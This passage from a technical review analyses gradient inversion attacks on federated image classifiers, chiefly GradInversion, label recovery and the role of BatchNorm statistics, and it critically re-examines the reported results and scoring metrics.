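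There is good evidence that these attacks often fail because of the search. Geiping and colleagues changed only the optimiser, keeping the same network and images, and the score rose from 5 to 20 dB. They also noted that the images recovered from a batch of 100 depended partly on the random starting point, and a new starting point can't supply information that the gradient lacks. More surprisingly, Du and colleagues got better reconstructions on GoogleNet, an image classifier, by matching only the gradient of one early block, which holds 2.27 per cent of the weights. LPIPS improved from 0.205 to 0.088, which makes sense only if the full gradient was too hard to match.

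## GradInversion: batches of 8 to 48 ImageNet images from ResNet-50

Geiping and colleagues had recovered ImageNet photographs one at a time, but only a few recognisable pictures from a batch of 100 tiny ones. In *See through Gradients*, Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021) attacked batches of 8 to 48 ImageNet photographs, each 224 × 224 pixels, using the gradient of a ResNet-50. Their attack, GradInversion, is the best-known evidence that averaging gradients over a batch does not protect images in a deep residual network. They wrote in the abstract that it recovers all the individual images "with high fidelity", even from large batches.

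Counting unknowns doesn't rule out reconstruction. A batch of 48 such photographs has about 7.2 million pixel values, and a ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, so the gradient has more than three entries for every unknown. The number of pixel values equals the number of weights at about 170 photographs.

The attacker is an honest-but-curious server that receives the gradient from one training step. The network's convolutional layers had already been trained with MoCo v2, a method that learns from images without labels. Yin and colleagues then trained only the last layer to classify ImageNet photographs, and the network got 71.0 per cent of them right.

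### Reading the labels from the last layer

GradInversion first works out the labels and then keeps them fixed. The last layer of a ResNet-50 receives 2,048 feature values per image and has 1,000 outputs, one for each class. Its weight gradient is a table with a row for each feature and a column for each class. For a single image, the entry for feature m and class n is

∂ℓ/∂W(m,n) = (pₙ − yₙ) · hₘ

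where hₘ is the value of the feature, pₙ is the network's probability for class n, and yₙ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. The features have passed through a ReLU and an average, so none of them is negative. The bracket is the error signal that Zhao and colleagues used, which is negative only for the true class, so only that class's column has negative entries.

In a batch, the columns are averages over the images. A class that one image belongs to gets a negative contribution from that image and positive contributions from all the others, which may outweigh it. Yin and colleagues therefore rank the classes by the lowest entry in each column and pick the B lowest-ranked classes. The rule works when an image has at least one strong feature that the other images mostly lack.

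In an example with two images, three classes and two features, the first image belongs to class 1 and has features (1, 0) and probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The second belongs to class 2 and has features (0, 5) and probabilities (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The averaged columns are (−0.15, 0.5) for class 1, (0.1, −0.75) for class 2 and (0.05, 0.25) for class 3. Their minima are −0.15, −0.75 and 0.05, so choosing the two lowest correctly identifies classes 1 and 2. An attacker who added up each column would get 0.35, −0.65 and 0.30, and would wrongly choose classes 2 and 3.

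Adding up the columns is how Yin and colleagues extended the earlier single-image rule of Zhao and colleagues to batches, so that they could compare the two. They used 10,000 ImageNet images, divided into batches without repeated labels. These are the percentages of labels recovered correctly on the validation set:

| Images in the batch | 1 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column sum | 100 | 96.08 | 90.32 | 82.27 | 82.13 |
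| Column minimum | 100 | 99.47 | 99.19 | 98.21 | 98.11 |

At 64 images, 98.21 per cent still means about one wrong label per batch.

The condition about repeated labels matters more than these small errors. The rule always returns B different classes, so it must be wrong whenever two images share one. If a client draws images at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a class repeats in about 3 per cent of batches of 8 and about two thirds of batches of 48. In a small example on a ResNet-34 in *High-Fidelity Gradient Inversion in Distributed Learning* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2024), the rule returned 0, 1, 198 and 298 for four images with the labels 0, 0, 1 and 1. The LPIPS of the reconstruction was 0.74, against 0.41 for four images with different labels.

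Geng, Mou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning*, found an even sharper drop on LeNet, a small convolutional network. GradInversion scored 19.96 dB on 16 ImageNet images with different labels, but 10.64 dB when two images shared a label. When one label occurred nine times, the rule got only 49 per cent of the labels right.

Later methods count the images in each class. Geng and colleagues run dummy images through the network to estimate the typical feature size and probabilities, then solve for the number of images that would explain each column. This recovered at least 94 per cent of the labels in batches of 4 to 256 images with repeated labels. A method in *Instance-wise Batch Label Restoration via Gradients in Federated Learning* (2023) works with batches of up to 4,096 images.

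An accuracy figure for label recovery is less impressive if it measures only which classes are in the batch and not how many images each class has. *GDBR* (2024), which concerns clients that encrypt part of the gradient, gives the example of a batch with 10 dogs and 6 cats. An attacker who learns only that the batch contains dogs and cats has perfect class-level accuracy but has not recovered the 16 labels.

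The sign argument also fails under some training recipes. Mixup, for instance, blends two images and their labels, so the target for a class may be 0.6 instead of 1. If the network gives that class a probability of 0.7, its error signal is positive. *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2024) deals with such soft labels.

Having the correct labels only partly solves the problem of repeated labels. When every label in a batch of 16 occurred twice, the attack by Geng and colleagues fused the images that shared a label, and its PSNR fell from 20.03 to 13.63 dB.

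### The terms of the objective

With the labels in hand, GradInversion starts from random noise x̂ and searches for a batch of images that makes the following sum small:

α_G · Σₗ ‖∇Wₗ(x̂) − ∇Wₗ‖ + α_TV · TV(x̂) + α₂ · ‖x̂‖ + α_BN · R_BN(x̂) + α_group · ‖x̂ − x̄‖

The first term is the Euclidean distance between the dummy gradient and the observed gradient, summed over the layers l. Yin and colleagues found that it worked better than the cosine distance Geiping and colleagues had recommended. Minimizing the Euclidean distance even gave a lower final cosine distance (0.110) than minimizing the cosine distance itself (0.139). Geiping and colleagues had found the opposite on small images, so the best choice of distance probably depends on the network and the other terms.

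The next two terms are simple image priors. One penalizes total variation, which Geiping and colleagues also used, and the other penalizes ‖x̂‖ to discourage extreme pixel values.

The BatchNorm term comes from DeepInversion, an earlier model inversion method by some of the same researchers, which makes realistic images from a trained network without any gradient. The term compares the dummy batch's mean and variance in every BatchNorm layer with a target:

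R_BN(x̂) = Σₗ ‖μₗ(x̂) − meanₗ‖ + Σₗ ‖σ²ₗ(x̂) − varianceₗ‖

The averages that a trained network stores for inference describe how each channel responds to ordinary photographs, from edge detectors in the early layers to channels that respond to whole objects in the late ones. An image of static may fool the classifier, but it will produce unusual means and variances in at least one layer. The term is an image prior when its target is the stored averages, since it then contains nothing specific to the private batch.

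Yin and colleagues mainly used a different target, the mean and variance of the private batch itself. ResNet-50 has 26,560 BatchNorm channels, so this gives the attacker 53,120 additional numbers computed from the private images. Yin and colleagues argued that distributed training commonly shares these statistics to update BatchNorm for everyone. Du and colleagues disagree because clients typically don't have to upload the statistics and can easily replace BatchNorm with another layer. They rank knowing the batch statistics one step below tampering with the model on their scale of assumptions.

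The last term deals with objects in the wrong place. A convolutional network responds in much the same way to an object wherever it appears, so separate runs of the attack reconstruct the same object with slightly different positions and details. GradInversion runs eight searches at once from different random starting points and pulls each towards a consensus image x̄. In the simple version, x̄ is the pixel-by-pixel average of the eight candidates. The full version uses image registration to warp each candidate into line with that average, then averages the aligned images. Registration starts after 5,000 iterations, when there is something to align, and repeats every 100 iterations.

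Each search takes 20,000 iterations, and the attack adds a little random noise at every update to encourage exploration.

### What each term adds

Yin and colleagues added the terms one at a time for a batch of eight photographs. The gradient distance is the mismatch that remained at the end of the search:

| Terms in use | Gradient distance | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random noise) | 8.625 | 9.96 | 1.351 |
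| Gradient distance only | 4.190 | 10.75 | 0.919 |
| + smoothness, pixel size and BatchNorm | 3.206 | 12.06 | 0.655 |
| + consensus by plain averaging | 2.918 | 12.26 | 0.578 |
| + consensus with registration | 2.685 | 12.93 | 0.484 |

With the gradient alone, the reconstructions stayed noisy and features of one photograph appeared in another. Adding the image priors and batch statistics let the search put details in the right image, and the consensus term moved objects to roughly the right place.

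The gradient distance is more informative than the likeness scores. The search that minimised only the gradient term ended with a worse gradient match than the searches that also had to satisfy other terms. It must have got stuck, because better-matching images existed. Even the full attack stopped at a distance of 2.685, nearly a third of its starting value, although the original photographs would match the gradient almost exactly. So at a batch size of eight, the search was failing well before the information in the gradient became the limit.

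### Comparison with earlier attacks

On the same task, Yin and colleagues compared GradInversion with four other methods. They gave three of these the true labels. The fourth, the original attack by Zhu and colleagues, searched for labels and images together. GradInversion correctly recovered all the labels itself.

| Method | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 9.96 | 1.351 |
| Attack of Zhu and colleagues | 10.25 | 1.319 |
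| DeepInversion (no gradient) | 10.13 | 0.728 |
| Search within an image generator, BigGAN | 10.15 | 0.722 |
| Attack of Geiping and colleagues | 11.70 | 0.749 |
| GradInversion, stored statistics | 11.24 | 0.633 |
| GradInversion, private batch's statistics | 12.93 | 0.484 |

GradInversion clearly performs best on both PSNR and LPIPS when it uses the private batch's statistics. With only the stored statistics, it has the best LPIPS of the remaining methods but a lower PSNR than the older attack by Geiping and colleagues.

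DeepInversion is a useful control because it does not use the gradient. It produces realistic pictures of the right classes, but the researchers saw little connection between those pictures and the original batch. Its LPIPS of 0.728 is still slightly better than that of the gradient-based attack by Geiping and colleagues, so an attacker can improve LPIPS a great deal just by making images look natural. DeepInversion achieves 0.623 of the total improvement of 0.867 from noise to the best GradInversion result. GradInversion with stored statistics adds 0.095, and knowing the private batch's statistics adds another 0.149. By this measure, knowing the batch's statistics, which is the most doubtful assumption, contributes more than matching the gradient does without them.

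All these scores seem to come from one batch of eight photographs, so the smaller gaps in the table might not hold for another batch. The dependence on batch statistics is better established. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (*Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, 2021) found that the attack by Geiping and colleagues also weakened considerably without these statistics.

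### Which network leaked most

Yin and colleagues attacked three trained networks with the same method:

| Network | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 12.93 | 0.484 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 11.77 | 0.584 |
| ResNet-18, standard training | 10.73 | 0.693 |

GradInversion concluded that gradients from a stronger feature extractor leak more, which would mean that greater depth does not protect the images. But Guo and colleagues found that reconstructions got steadily worse from ResNet-18 to ResNet-101.

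The two results may be compatible, because Guo and colleagues used the attack by Geiping and colleagues, which has no BatchNorm term. A ResNet-18 has 4,800 BatchNorm channels, so it gives GradInversion 9,600 batch statistics, compared with 53,120 from a ResNet-50. The deeper network may have leaked more partly because its statistics described the private batch in more detail. That can't explain the gap between the two ResNet-50s, which have the same layers. "Stronger" is also an odd word for the MoCo network, which leaked most, since it classified 71 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly and a ResNet-50 with standard training usually classifies about 76 per cent correctly. The MoCo network may have leaked most because its convolutional layers had never been fitted to the labels, so the classification loss may still have produced large gradients in them. A test that varied depth and training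 separately, with and without batch statistics, would settle this.

### Forty-eight images and the identification score

The largest batch had 48 photographs, the most that Yin and colleagues could process on a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. Less content could be recovered as the batch grew from 4 to 16 to 48. At 48, they sorted examples into photographs whose details were recovered, photographs where only the general subject was, and photographs from which no visual information was recovered. These examples contradict the abstract's claim that all the individual images can be recovered.

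The GradInversion paper introduced Image Identifiability Precision to measure how many photographs an attacker could pick out. For each reconstruction, the metric finds the most similar image in the original dataset and counts a success if it is the photograph the client used. It compares features from a network's final average-pooling layer, not pixels. At a batch size of 48, about 28 per cent of the photographs were identified correctly, or roughly 67 of the 240 tested.

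The 28 per cent rate is the strongest evidence in the paper. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs of each class, so an attacker who knew only the label would guess the right photograph 2 per cent of the time. The higher rate means that many reconstructions contained something specific to the original photograph, not just features typical of its class.

But a high identification score does not mean that a reconstruction is a faithful picture. An attacker can identify a private photograph this way only if they have a collection that includes it. That is realistic for checking whether a client trained on a known picture, but not for family photographs that have never left a phone. Pooled features also ignore where things are in the image, so a reconstruction can have high feature similarity with the wrong layout. Features are also what the gradient of the last layer exposes most directly.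 The experiment used the private batch's statistics, and the paper has no identification score without them.

### Why images with large gradients leak more

Some photographs were much easier to identify than others, and Yin and colleagues saw that reconstruction tended to work better for images with large gradients. When they built batches from the image with the largest gradient norm in each ImageNet class, the identification rate at a batch size of 48 nearly doubled.

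Geiping and colleagues had pointed out that images the network fits badly have long gradients. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.99, the error signal for that class is −0.01, and the image hardly affects the shared gradient. If the probability is 0.1, the signal is −0.9, ninety times as large. The average gradient of a mixed batch is therefore weighted towards the images the network fits worst. In a batch of 48, an image whose gradient is ten times as long as each of the others contributes 10/57, or about 18 per cent, of the total length, compared with 2 per cent if all the gradients were equally long.

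Dominating the average can't be the whole explanation, though, because every image in the special batches had a large gradient norm and no single image had to stand out. The weights in GradInversion's objective are fixed, so larger gradients also make the gradient term larger relative to the image priors. Photographs that a network fits badly are also often unusual members of their class, which makes them easier to distinguish from their neighbours in the dataset. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

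Whatever the cause, the atypical pictures, which may well be the more sensitive ones, are the most exposed.

### How faithful the reconstructions are

The PSNR scores don't support the claim of high fidelity. GradInversion starts from noise with a variance of 1, and ImageNet pixels also have a variance of about 1 after the usual normalisation. If the researchers normalised that way, about half of the noise's squared error against a photograph comes from the photograph's own variation and half from the noise. An image filled with the average colour would have only the error from the photograph's variation, so it would score about 3 dB higher than the noise, or roughly 13.0 dB. GradInversion's best result was 12.93 dB. The researchers aligned the images before computing PSNR, so small shifts in position can't explain the low score.

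GradInversion's pictures are still far more informative than a flat rectangle. They show recognisable animals and objects, often in the right pose and setting. LPIPS and the identification score reflect this, but PSNR largely does not. The attack recovers the content of many photographs, and sometimes much of their appearance, but not their exact pixels. The researchers report failures of their own, also from small batches of 4 and 8. A diver and a bird were missing from their reconstructed scenes, text and digits were visible but blurred, and faces had eyes, noses and mouths in the wrong arrangement. They suggest that ImageNet classification gives a network little need to use facial detail, so one trained to recognise people might leak faces better.

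In late 2021, Huang and colleagues restricted their analysis to the attack by Geiping and colleagues because no implementation of GradInversion was available. They also noted that GradInversion's main results depend on knowing the batch statistics. An open-source attack library, *Framework for Attacks against Privacy in Federated Learning*, has since included a version. GradInversion has six weighting constants, eight parallel runs and a registration step, so without the original code, a poor result from someone else's version may only mean that they tuned it differently.

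The rerun by Ye and colleagues broadly supports the published scores from one batch of eight, including the low PSNR. On a ResNet-34, with batches of eight ImageNet photographs that all had different labels, GradInversion averaged a PSNR of 13.22 dB and an LPIPS of 0.39 over 100 reconstructed images. Random noise scored 9.82 dB and 1.39, and the attack by Geiping and colleagues scored 11.99 dB and 0.58.

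Ye and colleagues later improved on GradInversion. Their attack matches the gradients of the deepest layers first, adds earlier layers in stages, and applies the image priors only after the content has begun to form. It also ignores a random 30 per cent of the gradient entries, which corrected the misplaced objects without eight parallel runs or registration. The attack reached a PSNR of 15.12 dB and an LPIPS of 0.33. Its BatchNorm term used the averages stored in the network.

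In a separate test they got better pictures by leaving out the gradient of the first group of blocks, with an LPIPS of 0.27 instead of 0.42 for the full gradient. Du and colleagues had seen the same pattern on GoogleNet, and here too it suggests that the difficulty lay in the search. LPIPS worsened steadily as the batch grew, but the researchers judged the pictures from batches of 32 to be high-fidelity and still recovered images from a batch of 64.

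## Batch normalisation: what changes when the attacker lacks the batch statistics

GradInversion worked best when the attacker knew the batch statistics, which a client doesn't have to send. Without them, the attacker can't easily repeat the calculation that produced the gradient.

### Three attackers with different knowledge

Huang and colleagues noticed that the attack by Geiping and colleagues also relied on the batch statistics, because its published code supplies them to the attacker along with the gradient. They reran the attack with three attackers. The first knew the exact batch statistics. The second knew only the averages that the network stores for inference, and normalised the dummy images with those. The third also knew only the stored averages but used them better, by normalising the dummy images with their own mean and variance, as the client's network does in training, and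 adding a penalty that kept that mean and variance close to the stored averages.

On a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images, the attacker got the best pictures with the exact statistics and poor ones when normalising with the stored averages. Letting the dummy images set their own statistics worked much better than the stored averages but lost some details. On a single ImageNet photograph, even this method produced nothing recognisable, even though Huang and colleagues chose the photograph that reconstructed best in their sample and kept the best of five runs.

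They also scored the attack on a trained ResNet-18 and 50 CIFAR-10 images, with the labels known. These are LPIPS scores, so lower means closer:

| | Batch of 16, exact statistics | Batch of 16, no batch statistics | Batch of 32, exact statistics | Batch of 32, no batch statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average image | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Best image | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

On average, reconstruction quality seems to fall only slightly without the batch statistics. It fell far more when the batch grew from one image to 16 (the average for single images was 0.19). Losing the statistics affected the best-recovered image more than the average one, probably because most images in these batches were recovered badly with or without them. The bottom row is the relevant one for a client worried about a single exposed photograph.

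The averages are also somewhat unreliable. For batches of 16 with exact statistics, Huang and colleagues report 0.45 in their main results but 0.41 in the appendix, which is supposed to repeat them. That difference is larger than the effect of the statistics at a batch size of 32.

### Why the stored averages are a poor substitute

If four images in a batch each produce a single value in one channel, and those values are 3, 9, 11 and 17, the batch mean is 10 and the variance is 25. The client's network therefore normalises the values to −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. If the network's stored mean is 8 and its stored variance is 30, an attacker who uses those gets −0.91, 0.18, 0.55 and 1.64 from the same values.

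The second image causes the most trouble. Its normalised value is negative in the client's calculation, so a ReLU after the BatchNorm layer replaces it with zero, but in the attacker's calculation the value is positive and passes through. Even an attacker who guessed all four images perfectly would therefore compute a different gradient from the one the client sent. A better optimiser will not fix this, because the search is aimed at the wrong images.

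The error is usually larger for smaller batches, because the mean of B random images typically differs from the long-run mean by about 1/√B times the standard deviation across images. That is a quarter of the standard deviation for 16 images and the full standard deviation for one. This may partly explain why the single ImageNet photograph was so hard to recover, although it also has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR image.

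If the attacker normalises the dummy images with the statistics of the dummy batch, the original images would reproduce the gradient exactly. But changing one dummy image then alters the normalised values of all the others, which makes the search harder.

### The backward pass in inference and training mode

Training mode also changes the error signals that travel back through the network, and the gradient consists of those signals multiplied by the layer inputs. Take one channel with N values, one for every position of every image in the batch. Let x̂ᵢ be a normalised value, eᵢ the error signal that reaches the BatchNorm layer's output from later layers, and δᵢ the signal that continues to the convolution before it. In inference mode the layer only multiplies by a fixed number and adds another, so

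δᵢ = (γ/s) · eᵢ

where s is the stored standard deviation. The signal for one image depends only on that image's own error.

In training mode, raising the input value xᵢ by a small amount h also raises the batch mean by h/N and the batch standard deviation by x̂ᵢ·h/N. Both changes move the normalised values of every other image. Adding up these effects, and leaving out the tiny constant ε, gives

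δᵢ = (γ/σ) · [ eᵢ − (1/N) Σₖ eₖ − x̂ᵢ · (1/N) Σₖ eₖx̂ₖ ]

*How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) derives the same formula to explain why BatchNorm makes training easier. The formula has two extra terms: one subtracts the average error signal of the whole batch, and the other subtracts the part of the error signal that rises and falls with the normalised values. Both contain sums over every image, so each image's signal depends on the others.

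Here are the same four images, with γ = 1. Suppose that only the fourth image produces an error signal, and that the stored statistics happen to equal the batch statistics, so that the forward pass is the same in both modes:

| Image | Input value | Normalised value | Error signal e | δ, inference mode | δ, training mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.048 |
| 2 | 9 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.036 |
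| 3 | 11 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.064 |
| 4 | 17 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.052 |

In inference mode, only the fourth image contributes to the gradient of the preceding layer. If that layer were fully connected and the first in the network, an attacker could recover the fourth image from the gradient, up to scale. In training mode, all four images contribute, and the third has the largest weight even though it had no error signal of its own.

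When a channel has only two values and they differ, batch normalisation always maps them to −1 and 1. Small changes to them therefore don't affect the loss, and no error signal passes back through the layer. *Unlocked Backpropagation using Wave Scattering* (2026), which treats error signals as waves, compares the layer in this case to a "total mirror". This case matters mainly for fully connected layers. In the first convolutional layer of a network for CIFAR images, two images supply 2,048 values per channel if the layer keeps the full resolution.

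With that many values, the extra terms remove only two patterns out of thousands, but removing them still matters to an attacker. The signals δᵢ always add up to zero, so any bias in the preceding layer has a gradient of zero, and the division formula fails even in a network that keeps its biases.

The gradient also does not depend on the overall contrast of the batch. If every pixel value in the batch doubles, the outputs of the first convolution and σ double too, so the normalised values and everything after them stay the same. The signals δᵢ halve while the inputs they multiply double, so the gradient stays the same for every weight. Adding one constant to every pixel changes the gradient only through the padding at the edges of the images, because the signals sum to zero. This applies to any network that starts with a convolution and a training-mode BatchNorm layer, as the standard ResNet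 does.

An attacker can't learn from the gradient whether the batch as a whole was pale or vivid, and can learn very little about how bright it was. The first layer's batch statistics would reveal both. Without them, the total variation term, which favours flat images, lowers the contrast, and the gradient term does not counteract this. That is a good reason to use the penalty from Huang and colleagues, which keeps the statistics of the dummy images close to the stored averages. They got their best pictures with a small penalty weight of 0.001.

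An attacker who knows the exact statistics can still go wrong by plugging them in as constants. This reproduces the client's forward pass, but the attacker's backward pass then follows the inference-mode formula, which lacks the two subtractions, so the original images would no longer produce the observed gradient. It is safer to let the dummy images determine their own statistics and penalise any difference from the known ones, as GradInversion does.

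### Calculating the batch statistics from the stored averages

A server can sometimes work out the batch statistics even if the client never sends them as such. In training mode, each BatchNorm layer updates its stored averages after every batch. The rule appears in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm*, which is part of a widely used deep-learning library:

new average = (1 − ρ) · old average + ρ · batch value

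The constant ρ, called momentum, is 0.1 by default. The server knows the old average because it sent it out with the model. If the client returns the new one along with its weights, the server can rearrange the rule:

batch value = (new average − (1 − ρ) · old average) / ρ

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Hoseini and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to give its strongest attacker the exact batch statistics.

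In the example channel, the stored mean was 8 and the batch mean was 10. The client's new stored mean is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2. The server computes (8.2 − 7.2) / 0.1 and gets 10.

The variance needs one more step, because PyTorch normalises with one variance and stores another. The four squared deviations from the mean add up to 100. PyTorch divides this by 4 to normalise, which gives 25, but by 3 for the stored average, which gives 33.33. If the old stored variance is 30, the new one is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 33.33 = 30.33. The server recovers 33.33 from the two stored variances and multiplies it by 3/4 to get 25. In a convolutional layer with thousands of values per channel, the correction is small enough for an attacker to skip.

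The calculation is exact only if the client takes a single step. After five steps, the new average contains five batch means. The server can remove the old average, but it is left with one weighted average per channel, in which the last batch counts for about 24 per cent and the first for 16 per cent. PyTorch also stores a counter of the batches each layer has processed. A client that returns the full contents of its BatchNorm layers therefore reveals how many steps it took, which is one of the settings an attacker needs to simulate several steps of local training.

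Clients can prevent all this by using BatchNorm without sharing its averages. Huang and colleagues recommend this and point to earlier federated systems that did it successfully. But each client then ends up with its own version of the BatchNorm layers, so training no longer produces one common model.

### Chest X-rays and the doubts about the code

The first serious test of an attack on clients that keep updating their BatchNorm layers used medical images. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) objected in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* that earlier work, including a study of medical images, had assumed clients train in inference mode, which is uncommon in practice.

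Researchers simulated nine hospitals that trained a ResNet-18 together for 100 rounds to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The network started from weights trained on ImageNet. Eight of the clients had between 8 and 512 training images and used batches of four or eight. The ninth, which the researchers called the high-risk client, had one image and sent an update after a single step. They repeated the main tests with colour photographs of the retina.

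Their attack extends GradInversion. It matches the client's weight update and penalises dummy images whose statistics differ from the stored averages that the client returned. The search starts from an average of many chest X-rays from a different public collection instead of random noise.

The new attack fails if the client doesn't send its BatchNorm statistics. It also failed against the high-risk client when it used weights other than the ones the server had sent out for that round. With the right weights and the BatchNorm statistics, it produced a recognisable X-ray, but the anatomy was incoherent unless the search began from the average chest X-ray. Starting from a retina image made the result worse. The older attack by Geiping and colleagues failed against the same client.

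Reconstructions got worse with larger batches and with more local steps. The researchers attribute the effect of local steps to errors that accumulate as the client's batch statistics change from step to step. Geiping and colleagues had seen no loss of quality after 100 tiny steps, but their client did not update its BatchNorm layers.

The scores need some care. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that an SSIM of about 0.5 still meant that nothing was recognisable. Chest X-rays all look alike, and the average X-ray that the attack started from already scored 0.37 against the private image. They therefore measured how far a reconstruction improves on its starting image:

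(SSIM of reconstruction − SSIM of starting image) / SSIM of starting image

A reconstruction with an SSIM of 0.5 would score (0.5 − 0.37) / 0.37 = 0.35, which counts as a leak even though the picture shows nothing recognisable. Even by this lenient measure, only the high-risk client leaked. For clients with more than one image, the reconstructions were less similar to the originals than the starting image was. The attack did produce convincing X-rays for those clients from late rounds of training, but they matched no particular patient. The researchers concluded that earlier studies had probably exaggerated the risk.

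Valadi and colleagues later looked at the published code and raised a more basic problem. In that code, they say, derivatives do not flow through the gradient-matching term. The program would compute how well the gradients match, but the answer would not move the pixels. The reconstructions would then come mostly from the BatchNorm penalty and the starting image, which can work for X-rays because they vary so little, but would not carry over to ordinary photographs. (They describe the data as MRI scans, but the study used X-rays and retina photographs.)

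If they are right, this result is not good evidence about gradients, but the client may still be leaking data. Their account would also explain why the attack depended so heavily on the batch statistics and the starting image. When the batch is a single image, the batch statistics describe that one patient's scan, and a ResNet-18 has 9,600 of them. A client who shares its BatchNorm averages after one step on one image may reveal the scan even if it hides the gradient.

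### Pre-activation and post-activation ResNet-18

Valadi and colleagues also ran their own experiments on clients in training mode. They attacked pre-activation and post-activation versions of ResNet-18, with the same depth and width, using a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images.

They gave the attacker three kinds of guidance. In the most favourable case the client shares its stored averages and the attacker solves for the exact batch statistics. In another, the client shares nothing and the attacker looks for substitutes. The attacker runs batches of public images through the network, keeps the statistics of the batches that best reproduce the observed gradient, and uses those as a target. For comparison, they also ran the method of Huang and colleagues, which uses the stored averages as the target without solving for anything. The scores are SSIM, so higher means closer:

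| Target for the dummy images' statistics | Pre-activation | Post-activation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact batch statistics | 0.054 | 0.041 |
| Statistics of selected public images | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| Stored averages | 0.030 | 0.013 |

Valadi and colleagues conclude that the attack consistently succeeds on the pre-activation network, where the reconstructions retain semantic structure, and fails on the post-activation network, where the images contain nothing meaningful. They say that moving the normalisation layer is enough to determine whether the attack is feasible.

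The scores don't support such a sharp division. All of them are close to zero, and they remain so in the revised version of October 2026. The pre-activation network with substitute statistics, which they count as a success, scored 0.040, while a post-activation network they count as a failure scored 0.041. In another of their experiments, on an object detector, a uniformly grey reconstruction scored 0.016. On ImageNet, one of their reconstructions scored 0.338 but showed only faint traces of colour.

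The verdicts therefore depend on judging the pictures by eye. That is reasonable, since people are good at recognising a horse or a truck, but it doesn't explain the low scores. If the images really are recognisable, something in the scoring may be wrong. Perhaps the attacker recovers two pictures with the same label in swapped positions, and a program that compares them position by position gives both a low score. But this is only a guess, and it would affect only part of the batch.

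Unreliable SSIM scores would affect more than the table, because Valadi and colleagues used SSIM to tune the attack. In each case they tried many combinations of attack settings and kept the one with the highest SSIM against the original. This favours the attacker, who wouldn't have the originals in practice. But if SSIM is a poor measure of visible likeness in this range, the tuning may have missed settings that give better pictures, and a failure on the post-activation network would be weaker evidence that the images can't be recovered. Valadi and colleagues also checked the pictures by eye, which reduces this risk.

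The failure on post-activation networks is also hard to reconcile with GradInversion's success on a standard ResNet-50, which is a post-activation network. Valadi and colleagues reply that it is hard to tell which conditions made GradInversion work because there is no public implementation. The complaint is fair, but it does not show that GradInversion's result was wrong.

An earlier version of their study suggested that the layout matters because normalisation after a convolution makes the backward pass more non-linear and so obscures the gradient. The backward formula suggests a more specific explanation. In a post-activation block, a BatchNorm layer follows every convolution, so every convolution's gradient is computed from error signals already mixed across the batch. In a pre-activation block, the last convolution feeds directly into the addition. Part of its error signal returns along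 the skip connections of the following blocks without passing through their BatchNorm layers, so the signals of different images mix less. No one seems to have tested this explanation. A simple test would compare, within the same network, how well the attack matches the gradients of convolutions that feed directly into an addition and those followed by BatchNorm.

When a client withholds its batch statistics, a larger batch makes them easier to guess, because they are closer to those of the whole population, but it also gives the attacker more images to separate. Valadi and colleagues observed a "sweet spot" for the attacker at medium batch sizes. Withholding the statistics may therefore protect a client more when its batch is very small, which is when it otherwise has the least protection.

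### Input-dependent normalisation and fixed rescaling

In the revised version, Valadi and colleagues interpret their results more generally to mean that normalisation hinders the attack when it depends on the current input and makes it possible when it is a fixed rescaling. BatchNorm is a fixed rescaling in inference mode but depends on the input in training mode. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which many newer networks use, also depends on the input because it rescales each image by its own statistics.

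The two backward formulas for BatchNorm support this interpretation, and *Unlocked Backpropagation using Wave Scattering* also finds that the images in a batch decouple completely when the statistics are fixed.

LayerNorm's statistics depend on the input, but the attacker can compute them directly from a dummy image. The original image would therefore always reproduce the gradient exactly, whatever the batch size. LayerNorm may still make the search harder, but for a different reason than batch normalisation does, so grouping the two together could mislead. Valadi and colleagues had earlier suggested that LayerNorm might be more robust because it gives the attacker no shared signal from the batch. That is true, but it also means the attacker has no unknown batch statistics to guess.

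The experimental evidence for the general reading is thin. Valadi and colleagues used one target for each setting, judged success by eye, and do not present the pattern as causal. Their results also include exceptions. They count the attack on the pre-activation ResNet-18 as a success, although that network ran in training mode. The attack on Swin-T, an image model that uses LayerNorm, produced partial reconstructions from single images. Fixed rescaling was not enough by itself, since the attack on the object detector produced the uniformly grey picture even though the detector was in inference mode. The cleanest test would compute the gradient of the same images in both modes, using the same network and weights, and run an equally well-tuned attack on each gradient. Repeating this over many batches would show how much the mode itself matters.

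Inference mode may also be more realistic than Valadi and colleagues suggest. Object detectors often train with frozen BatchNorm layers, which use fixed statistics. Two of the detectors in their study, RetinaNet and DETR, come with frozen layers, and the researchers had to replace RetinaNet's to test it in training mode. Freezing a model's BatchNorm layers during fine-tuning also makes the attack easier.

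This leaves clients with conflicting advice. Du and colleagues thought BatchNorm was easy to replace, and *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) notes that federated models may omit it for privacy, which rules out attacks built on its statistics. But Huang and colleagues warn that an attacker has no statistics to guess if the network has no BatchNorm or normalises with fixed numbers, so they advise keeping the layers and hiding the statistics. The algebra favours Huang and colleagues if the alternative is a fixed rescaling. If the alternative is LayerNorm, the choice depends on how much harder LayerNorm makes the attacker's search, which the ResNet-18 experiments do not measure.

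## Skip connections: what cutting them from a ResNet does to the attack

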